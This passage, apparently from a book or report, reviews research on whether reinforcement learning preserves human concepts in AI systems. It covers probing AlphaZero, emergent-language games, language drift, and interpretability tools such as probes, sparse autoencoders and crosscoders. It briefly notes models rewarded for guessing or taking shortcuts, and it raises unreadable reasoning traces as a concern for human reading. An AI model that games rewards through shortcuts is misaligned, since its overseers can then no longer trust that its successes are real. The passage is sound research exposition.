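DeepMind trained AlphaZero, the chess program whose ideas grandmasters studied, without showing it any human games. It is close to the extreme case for the detachment view. If only human data keeps a system's concepts human, a system trained without any should have developed different ones.

AlphaZero begins as a network with random weights and learns by playing against itself, with no reward for playing like a person. For each position, the network gives every move a probability and estimates the likely result of the game. A tree search uses both to look ahead. Training then adjusts the move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and the estimate towards the actual result.

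### Probing for human chess concepts

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched the network for human concepts at successive points over a million training steps. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to each position. "Has both bishops" is 1 or 0, and "mobility" scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They took broad concepts, such as king safety and threats, from the evaluation code of a conventional chess program, Stockfish 8, and wrote another 116 for narrower features such as pins and forks.

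For every concept, layer and stage of training, they fitted a linear probe, which is a simple predictor like the one in the algebra example. Each layer has 16,384 activations, z. If c is the value of a numerical concept, the probe is the set of weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe must predict the concept from a small part of the layer. McGrath and colleagues fitted these probes to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They scored the probes with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. As controls, they fitted some probes that used the raw board as input instead of the activations, and others that predicted random numbers instead of concepts.

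From about 32,000 training steps onwards, many human concepts became much easier to predict from the network's activations. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the raw board, which suggests that the network had computed them. A second training run produced very similar results.

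The researchers also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter later, from 32,000 steps. The relative values of the pieces settled close to the ones beginners learn. Before seeing these results, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between early versions and noticed a similar order. He found that the version at 32,000 steps was much better at judging material than the one at 16,000, and that the version at 64,000 was better at judging king safety.

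Probes predicted other concepts less well. Those for several pawn concepts had low scores throughout, and a few scored close to zero. The probe for "threats" did only moderately well, and "imbalance", which covers unequal exchanges of pieces, became harder to predict in later layers. Some of these failures may be due to the method. There are usually more pawns than other pieces on the board, so a probe that can use only a few activations may miss information about them. Stockfish's "threats" score also includes a judgement of how serious each threat is, and AlphaZero might detect the same threats but weigh them differently.

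Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong, it scored 12 higher for White than Stockfish did. White could take Black's queen in all 12, which explains the difference. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search looks further ahead during exchanges, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them itself. A poor match with a human-written formula therefore doesn't necessarily indicate an alien concept.

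A good match is not conclusive either, because a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. The positions also all came from human games, which may have favoured human concepts. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into components without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the components in later layers. Human concepts were present in AlphaZero, but they may have been only part of what it had learned.

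### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people might not. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it chooses and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction v in the activations that distinguished the chosen line from the rejected ones. Using as few non-zero entries as possible, v had to satisfy

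v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

at every move t. They reversed the inequality for plans whose purpose was to prevent something.

This produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and directions that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it, trained that version on some of the positions, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's activations, using either human games or AlphaZero's own. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of all candidates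 passed both tests.

Four leading grandmasters then took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper does not identify which score belongs to whom:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
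|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put it where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". On this concept, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

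Provoking a pawn in this way is familiar in human chess, but the long-term plan it allows may be new. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero often differs from people in when it applies concepts and how it combines them, for example by giving less weight to material and more to space. These differences fit the weak form of the detachment view, in which training adds to human concepts without replacing them.

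The total score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and the players may have learned AlphaZero's general preferences instead of particular concepts. The researchers checked for general learning in the student network, which improved more when they trained it on a concept's own examples than on random positions. They did not make this comparison for the grandmasters. The teaching seems to have failed for at least one concept, since a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

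The results also do not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned. Many of the 97.6% that failed the first filter were probably not general concepts at all, rather than concepts beyond human reach. But the method would tend to exclude any concepts that are very hard to teach.

Schut and colleagues also tested human concepts, using puzzles that people had grouped by strategic theme. They found a direction in AlphaZero's activations for each theme and strengthened it. This could make AlphaZero solve more of the puzzles on that theme, especially when the direction had also worked well on new positions. AlphaZero therefore seems to use at least some human concepts when it chooses a move.

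### A signalling game with photographs

Networks that learn to communicate through reward alone produced a very different result. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a game for two networks, a Sender and a Receiver. One round goes as follows:

1. The experimenters' program selects photographs of two different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and marks the beaver as the target.
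2. The Sender receives both photographs, with the target always on the left, and sends one of 100 symbols.
3. The Receiver gets the symbol and the same photographs in random order, and chooses one.
4. If it chooses the beaver, both networks receive a reward of 1. Training then makes their successful choices more likely.

The symbols mean nothing at first. If the Receiver happens to respond correctly to one, the reward strengthens the Sender's use of that symbol and the Receiver's response to it, and a convention can develop. In 96 of 100 runs, the networks learned to succeed at least 80% of the time.

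To check whether any symbol had come to mean something like "beaver", Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar each pair of photographs was in the Sender's activations, did the same for the Receiver, and correlated the two sets of similarities. In successful runs the correlation was 0.98, so the two networks represented the photographs in almost the same way. But the networks' similarities had a correlation of only 0.33 with those in the original input. Two photographs of avocados that were similar in the input had become dissimilar for the Sender, while photographs of a cabin in a field and of a telephone had become nearly identical.

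The researchers then gave random noise to networks trained on photographs, and the networks still succeeded 95% of the time. When the researchers swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols apparently expressed a comparison between the two inputs, not the kind of object in either.

The networks can succeed without recognising what the pictures show. For example, if the Sender uses one symbol for "the target is the brighter picture" and another for "the target is the darker picture", the Receiver can always find the target. Choosing between two pictures takes one bit of information, whereas naming one of the 463 kinds of object in the study would take almost nine. The networks' actual rule was probably more complicated than brightness, but the reward did not require them to learn categories.

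In a harder version of the game, the Sender and Receiver were shown different photographs of the same kinds of object. A rule based on brightness would often fail here, because one photograph might show a beaver in sunlight and the other a beaver in shade. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and the best networks still did well on noise. However, photographs from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, became somewhat more similar in the Sender's activations than in the input, whereas in the easier game they had become less similar. This is weak evidence that networks form more human-like categories when the task requires them.

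The networks could have used human categories from the start, because their inputs came from a vision network that had learned to sort photographs by human labels. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that such studies usually rely on fixed vision networks, so the studies show how the invented language relates to the input.

Bouchacourt and Baroni showed that their networks' symbols did not stand for the categories people would have expected, but people may still be able to understand the networks' rule. "Brighter than" is a human concept, and the researchers did not try to teach the rule to anyone.

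### Three kinds of drift

Language models start from human text, so experiments that apply reinforcement learning to networks already trained on English are a closer comparison. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained at Facebook to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The networks were first trained to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers updated only one negotiator at a time and kept its partner fixed, because updating both had led to "divergence from human language". After every four rounds of reinforcement learning, they also did one update on the human dialogues.

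With these precautions, the English changed little. The trained network's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which Lewis and colleagues say could reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English. The strongest negotiator, which also planned by simulating the rest of the conversation, sometimes used familiar phrases oddly, opening with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, people rarely kept bargaining after such an opening, so the network may have learned that the words helped an offer succeed.

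Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished three kinds of drift in a similar picture game, in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes:

- Structural drift makes a message less fluent or grammatical. One speaker wrote "it is camping camping", and went on repeating the last word. The researchers measured this by how probable the message was according to an ordinary language model.
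- Semantic drift, in their narrower sense of the term, makes a message untrue of the picture, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. They measured it by how probable the message was according to a model that could also see the picture.
- Pragmatic drift occurs when the speaker's partner understands a message differently from a person. They estimated it from the gap between the partner's success and people's.

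Their results on the harder pairs of pictures show how much the starting point matters. Guessing would give 0.50:

| How the speaker learned | Success with its partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with invented symbols | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Human captions only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Frozen caption model, with reward used to choose among its sentences | 0.83 | 0.86 |

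The invented language worked best between the networks and was useless to people. Training with reward also made the English-speaking network harder for people to understand, although the KL penalty reduced this effect. The researchers mixed messages from different speakers so that these people could not learn the speakers' habits, whereas the grandmasters had lessons. A person who studied the invented symbols might have done better than chance.

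Pragmatic drift can happen even when people wrote every sentence. In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. When training also changed both networks' vision, the partner's success rate rose from 0.88 to 0.96, while people's fell from 0.92 to 0.88. In one case, the partner chose correctly from the caption "Mike has a hat", although it was true of both pictures. The caption had perhaps come to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, or that one picture had darker pixels.

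None of the three measures shows whether a concept has changed. Structural drift changes the string of words, while the other two mostly concern which words stand for which concepts. For example, a yellow hat is an ordinary human concept, even if "Mike has a hat" is a misleading way to express it.

### Why chess and the picture games came out differently

The most likely explanation is that chess rewards many more distinctions. AlphaZero's network must estimate the result of a huge variety of positions against an opponent that improves as it does. A rule as crude as comparing brightness would lose games. Ideas such as king safety help predict the winner in many different positions, so a network that learns them gains an advantage.

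People also developed their chess concepts to win at chess, which is what AlphaZero is trained to do. But they use the concept of a beaver to predict what the animal eats, where it lives and what it will do to a tree. A network trained only to tell a beaver from a bayonet doesn't have to make these predictions, so the category is of little use to it.

AlphaZero's choice of openings suggests that chance can decide what a system learns when the reward does not favour one option. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs on a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply. Chess theory regards the two replies as about equally good, and random differences between runs seem to have determined which one each run preferred, just as chance can decide which code the parcel model writes. But the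 broad human concepts appeared in both of the runs that the researchers probed.

Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured concepts. McGrath and colleagues tested whether a probe could find a particular human concept in a layer. Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the overall pattern of similarities. A network could score badly on that measure and still keep enough information for a probe to recognise a beaver. The networks' success on noise shows that they did not need such information to communicate, but they may still have had it.

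### How far the results apply to language models

Mathematics and programming are more like chess than the picture games. People developed concepts such as a valid step or a memory leak for the same purposes that the rewards serve, so extended training on outcomes could strengthen those concepts and add new ones that experts could learn. But when a task has a shortcut, as some multiple-choice questions do, a model may succeed without the concepts the task was meant to test.

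AlphaZero gives almost no evidence about fairness or honesty, since neither helps to win at chess. It also started with no concepts, so its training could not show whether outcome reward erodes concepts a system already has, which is the main issue for the strong form of the detachment view. AlphaZero also received more feedback than strict outcome reward provides, because its search suggested better move probabilities for each position, whereas GRPO gives a whole trace a single number.

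The experiments with English captions are closer to how developers train language models. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on invented languages, says that language drift arises when developers combine supervised language training with reinforcement learning, as they do for reasoning models. But the speaker models in these experiments were tiny. The ones Lazaridou and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 2,685 words and had learned English only from captions. The habits a large model learns in pretraining may be much harder to change.

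In another respect, reasoning models may be more prone to drift. Lewis and colleagues could freeze one negotiating model while training the other. With a reasoning trace, the same network does the writing and the reading, so every update changes how it does both.

Training speakers with a frozen listener, one that no longer changes, can make them easier for people to understand. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. People then understood three of them better, including the one with the KL penalty, whose success with people rose from 0.69 to 0.75. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports a related method that ties the meaning of messages to pictures. Developers could similarly reward a reasoning model for traces that help a frozen earlier copy of it reach the answer.

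## How far reinforcement learning changes a language model's internal concepts

Unlike AlphaZero, which began training with no human concepts, a language model starts reinforcement learning with concepts it formed from human text. Researchers can therefore test the detachment view by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. In open models they have mostly found small changes, but most of these models were small or had short training runs, and every method of comparison can miss a change in concepts.

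### How many weights change

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine its activations on any text. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By that standard, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of training that rewarded almost only outcomes. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

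Mukherjee and colleagues think this is mainly because reinforcement learning trains a model on text that it wrote itself, or on very similar text. The model already assigns high probability to such text, so small adjustments are enough. Adding a KL penalty made little difference to the number of weights that changed, so training without the penalty may also leave most weights unchanged.

The weights that do change could still affect any concept. In the 7-billion-weight DeepSeekMath model, training changed 31.5% of the weights, or about 2.2 billion. The changes reached nearly every layer, and within each weight matrix they had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This means they can alter activations along almost any direction, rather than only the few that a low-rank change could affect. Rounding may also hide some changes, because the models store weights in a 16-bit format in which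 a number near 0.02 can move only in steps of about 0.0001, and much smaller changes are lost.

Training would most simply cause the strong form of detachment, in which a model stops using human concepts, by overwriting most of the network. These figures are evidence against such extensive overwriting, but they can't show that any particular concept survived.

### How far the activations move

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared activations instead. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems only. They trained one copy with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers. The other two learned to imitate correct responses from a larger Qwen3 model, which had its reasoning mode on for one copy and off for the other.

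For each layer, Huan and colleagues found the two directions along which the activations varied most and calculated the average position along them. They then averaged over all the layers and measured the distance between the original model's position and each copy's:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks without much reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
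| Imitation, reasoning mode on | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Imitation, reasoning mode off | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

Reinforcement learning moved the activations least on all three kinds of task, but on tasks that involve little reasoning, such as following instructions, it moved them only slightly less than imitation with reasoning did. Concepts like fairness and honesty are more likely to matter in these tasks than in mathematics. The average score on these tasks rose from 45.7 to 53.2 after reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1 after imitation with reasoning. Because shifts of almost the same size accompanied opposite results, the size of a shift is poor evidence of what changed.

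The average position of a model's activations can also stay the same when a concept changes. When the parcel model switches from the packers' idea of "fragile" to what breaks on the belt, ten parcels leave the category and ten others join it. If each parcel moves the activations by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

Huan and colleagues also checked how the original model would have ranked the tokens that its trained copies wrote. On one riddle, the original model ranked 15 of the reinforcement learning copy's tokens differently, compared with 390 tokens from a copy trained to imitate another model's traces. The 15 included common words such as "now" and "this". Imitation therefore seems to change a model's wording more than moderate outcome training does, which is a reason to suspect midtraining when a strange word appears.

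### Carrying a probe from one model to the next

To find out what happened to a particular concept, researchers can fit a linear probe to the earlier model and try it on the later one. For the algebra checker, they would:

1. Fit the probe to the earlier model's activations on steps that people have labelled valid or faulty.
2. Run the same steps through the later model and apply the old probe without adjusting it.
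3. Fit a new probe to the later model's activations and test it on steps that the fitting did not include.

McGrath and colleagues fitted new probes throughout AlphaZero's training, which shows when a concept is present but not whether it has moved. Using the old probe as well distinguishes these cases. Suppose it was right 95% of the time on the earlier model:

| Old probe on later model | New probe on later model | Likely explanation |
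|---|---|---|
| 94% | 95% | The concept is where it was |
| 60% | 95% | The concept is present along a different direction |
| 60% | 62% | A simple classifier can no longer find the concept |

If both probes fail, the model may have lost the concept, as the strong form predicts, or may represent it in a more complicated form. If both succeed, the weak form could still be true, because the model could have gained a new concept alongside the old one. Only intervening on the probe's direction could show whether the model still uses the old concept.

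### Why an old dictionary may fit a new model badly

A probe can find only the concepts that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of features, often called a dictionary, from the activations themselves. In a common version, an encoder calculates a strength z for every feature and sets all but the largest few to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation x by adding up the features' directions d in proportion to their strengths:

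x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training makes the rebuilt activation x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as the start of a new step. Researchers measure the dictionary's fit by the share of variance it explains:

1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

where x̄ is the average activation.

Suppose a dictionary fitted before outcome training explains 90% of the variance at that time but only 80% afterwards. The gap might seem to consist of new concepts. These invented figures show four changes that would each produce it, with the original variance set to 100:

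| | Explained | Unexplained | Total | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| New features appear | 90 | 22.5 | 112.5 | 80% |
| Features in the dictionary become a third weaker | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| Old features missing from the dictionary become 50% stronger | 90 | 22.5 | 112.5 | 80% |
| The text is unfamiliar | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

Existing features can become stronger or weaker without any new concept, and their variance changes with the square of their strength. Features that keep two-thirds of their strength keep four-ninths of their variance, so a variance of 90 falls to 40. Features that become 1.5 times as strong have 2.25 times the variance, so a variance of 10 rises to 22.5.

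Unfamiliar text is a likely cause, because outcome training often changes how a model writes, and it is the easiest cause to check for. Researchers can run the later model's traces through the earlier model. If the dictionary explains only 80% in the earlier model too, the text accounts for the gap, but if it still explains 90%, the model has changed. They should also run ordinary text through the later model, because a new feature may be active only in reasoning traces.

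If the text is held constant and the features in the dictionary have merely become weaker, the unexplained variance will stay at 10. If it has risen to 22.5, researchers can fit extra features to whatever the old dictionary fails to rebuild and then look for those features in the earlier model. If they are active there at two-thirds of the strength, they are old features that the dictionary missed. If they are absent, reinforcement learning added them, which would support the weak form only if people also lacked the concepts.

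### Dictionaries fitted to several checkpoints

The features a dictionary finds depend heavily on chance, so researchers cannot simply fit a second dictionary to the later model and compare the two lists of features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which large dictionaries fitted to the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

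Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this problem by fitting one dictionary to the pooled activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its checkpoints from GRPO training. They measured how strongly each feature was active at 13 checkpoints. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change was 0.013 in an early layer and 0.060 in a late one, close to where the model chooses its next token. Features that responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps became stronger, while those that responded to connecting text and to the objects and units in a problem became weaker.

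Du and colleagues added the directions of the stronger features to the original model's activations. The share of its answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. The share that were correct in any format changed much less. Most of the improvement therefore came from putting answers where the grading program could find them, which doesn't require a new concept.

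Another 2,000 steps of training improved the reasoning, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain, so the improvement seems to depend on when these features become active during a calculation.

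This is evidence against the strong form in a small model, but weaker evidence against new concepts. Du and colleagues fitted the dictionary to activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so a feature that appeared only in the middle of a long trace could easily be missing from it.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports more apparent novelty. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is outcome training with automatically checked answers. The researchers fitted a dictionary to a model at the end of a 58-step run, then applied it to models trained on easy, medium or hard problems. They counted features whose activity became more closely tied to a preset list of reasoning words in one model but not in the others. Training on hard problems produced 35 such features, compared with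 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium.

The paper describes the 35 features as qualitatively new, but the count includes any feature that became sufficiently more active on those words, even if the model had it from the start. Training on hard problems also strengthened features for filler words, the letters that name points in geometry, and subscripts in formulas. The model trained on hard problems scored 65.0% on a mathematics benchmark, while a model trained on all the problems scored 72.2%. In some of the paper's examples, a model was rewarded for guessing the answer or taking a shortcut. So these features may reflect bad habits more than concepts that people lack.

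### Fitting one set of features to two models

A crosscoder learns features from two models at the same time. Researchers run the same text through both and record a pair of activations at each token. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets out the standard calculation. Each model has its own encoder, E, and the crosscoder averages their outputs:

u = ½(E_before x_before + E_after x_after)

It keeps only the largest strengths in u. Each model's own decoder then rebuilds that model's activation from this common list, so every feature i has one direction in the earlier model and another in the later one. The lengths of the two directions show where the feature matters:

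Rᵢ = |dᵢ before| / (|dᵢ before| + |dᵢ after|)

If both lengths are 1, R is 0.5 and the models share the feature. Lengths of 0.05 and 0.95 give an R of 0.05, which marks the feature as new, and reversing them gives an R of 0.95, which marks it as lost. A concept that only moved to another direction still counts as shared, because each model has its own direction for the feature.

The crosscoder might also count a concept as shared when its boundaries have changed. It gives each feature a single strength for both models, so it could represent the packers' "fragile" and the parcel model's new category as one feature, with a few small corrections. Conversely, it can mislabel an old feature as new, because the limit on active features sometimes makes it omit a weak feature from one model's description.

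With this method, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) examined the activations just before a reasoning model wrote "wait". Most features were shared with the base model. The features that made "wait" less likely included more that belonged only to the reasoning model, and often corresponded to restarting or concluding a line of thought. Strengthening or weakening certain features made the model wrap up its answer or keep reasoning. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traced tool use, another effect of training, to one feature. These features may be new to the model, but people already understand what it means to start again, finish an argument or use a tool.

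*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two open reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The comparison used 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chat conversations, so it would probably miss a feature that either model used only in its reasoning traces. It also can't show what reinforcement learning changed, because neither model is an earlier version of the other.

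### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff and colleagues doubted that a list of features could capture what reasoning models learn. They suspected that the base model could already perform each kind of reasoning step and that training taught it when to use them. To test this, they tried to turn the base model into a reasoning model by steering it:

1. They fitted a very small dictionary, of 5 to 15 features, to the reasoning model's average activations over each sentence of its traces. A language model then described what each feature's sentences did, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
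2. For each category, they learned a vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would.
3. They let the base model write. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the program added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model this combination closed. On a mathematics benchmark, for example, the largest base model scored 61.1%, the combination 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so the combination closed 60% of the gap. For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the average over three benchmarks was about 76%. For four models trained to imitate R1's traces, it was only 11%.

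The program steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning, so the base model generated most of the solution text without steering. When Venhoff and colleagues chose categories at random, the share recovered fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models they tested. With random vectors, the steered base model did worse than the base model alone.

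They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already perform, whereas imitation can teach it new ones. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning creates many new concepts, but doesn't rule them out, because the reasoning model still decided when to steer the base model. Training could have given the reasoning model a strange new concept for recognising a failing argument. It could then have used that concept to decide when to steer, and the base model would have needed only the ordinary step of starting again.

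The combination also closed less of the gap for larger models. On the same benchmark, it closed 95% and 83% for the two smallest models trained by reinforcement learning, but 50% and 60% for the two largest. The rest of the gap could come from new concepts, or the vectors could be a crude way to produce a complicated kind of step. The experiment provides no evidence about the strong form because it tested what the base model could do, not which concepts the reasoning model had stopped using.

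### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Another group of researchers compares the problems a model can solve before and after training. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more common, the model had little need for new concepts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, this is

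1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raises the rate on one to 50% and lowers it on the other to zero:

| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 25% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given a few attempts at a problem, but worse when given many. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

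With so many attempts, a model might reach some answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on R1's traces solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed. Du and colleagues retested a base model on 29 problems that it had got wrong and its trained version had got right, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

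Critics reply that the total number of problems solved can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems and found that some the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable. More problems became unsolvable as training continued, so the total still fell.

Custom-made problems give clearer examples. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem in one synthetic family, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved them all. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe first trained a small Transformer on elementary rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what it had learned. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers, and it learned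 to solve problems that it had previously rarely solved even with many more attempts. A Qwen model that simplified logic circuits learned to combine several steps into one. In 16 attempts, it found valid short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. It also used the combined steps on variables it had not practised with.

These results show that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but a new ability need not involve a new concept. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long argument shrinks exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes 20 steps in a row only 0.004% of the time, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts is only about 4%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it completes all 20 steps 36% of the time, even though it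 has only become more reliable at things it could already do.

The combined steps that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed are closer to new concepts, but people could probably learn them, much as students learn to factorise a difference of squares without writing out each line. They could also check such a step in a logic circuit by listing every combination of inputs. This fits a mild version of the weak form, in which the model gains concepts that people don't yet have but could acquire.

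The problems that models stop solving after training do not establish the strong form, because a model can still have the concepts a solution needs but no longer try that approach. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as varied as the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts, so a lack of variety does not fully explain the loss. To find out whether concepts had disappeared, researchers would have to take probes that detect them in the base model and apply them to the trained model as it works on the problems it no longer solves.

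The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the effect of training depends on how difficult the task is for the base model. Training makes success more common on tasks the model already solves fairly often, and it may produce something new on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would let a model surpass its base model.

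### Run length, choice of task and labels

Most of this evidence comes from models with no more than 32 billion parameters and from training runs that were short by the standards of large developers. R1-Zero's run was the longest and largest of those described here, but Mukherjee and colleagues compared only its weights. Outsiders cannot compare the weights of o3, the model with the strangest vocabulary, because OpenAI has not released them. A small effect in a 58-step run could accumulate over thousands of steps or level off. In the run that Du and colleagues studied, about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps.

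Nearly all the tasks were also mathematics, programming or logic, where even the detachment view predicts little change because human concepts already work well.

Feature labels can also make a model's concepts look more human than they are. To label a feature, a person or a language model usually reads the examples that activate it most strongly and writes a short description. For the parcel model's new category, those examples might be glasses and vases, and the label would be "fragile objects". Venhoff and colleagues checked the labels for one model and found that 14 of 15 matched a person's description. This shows that two readers interpreted the examples the same way, but both could have missed unusual limits on what activates the feature. A stricter check would give people the label and ask them to predict the feature's activity on new cases, including sturdy objects that break on the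 belt and fragile ones that survive.

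## Reading the concepts behind an unreadable passage

Researchers can turn a single activation directly into words instead of labelling features from examples, and they could do this when a model writes "overshadow" or "illusions". If the network represents "override" while it writes "overshadow", only the notation has changed.

### The logit lens

A language model chooses each token by multiplying its final activation by a fixed matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In 2020, nostalgebraist tried the same matrix on activations from earlier layers. For an activation h, this "logit lens" is

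lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens the model would be most likely to write if it skipped its remaining layers. It often makes sense because each layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it, so neighbouring layers represent things in similar ways.

The similarity fades with distance from the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper instead proposes the tuned lens, which applies a correction to each layer, trained to predict the model's final output.

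### A reasoning trace in cipher

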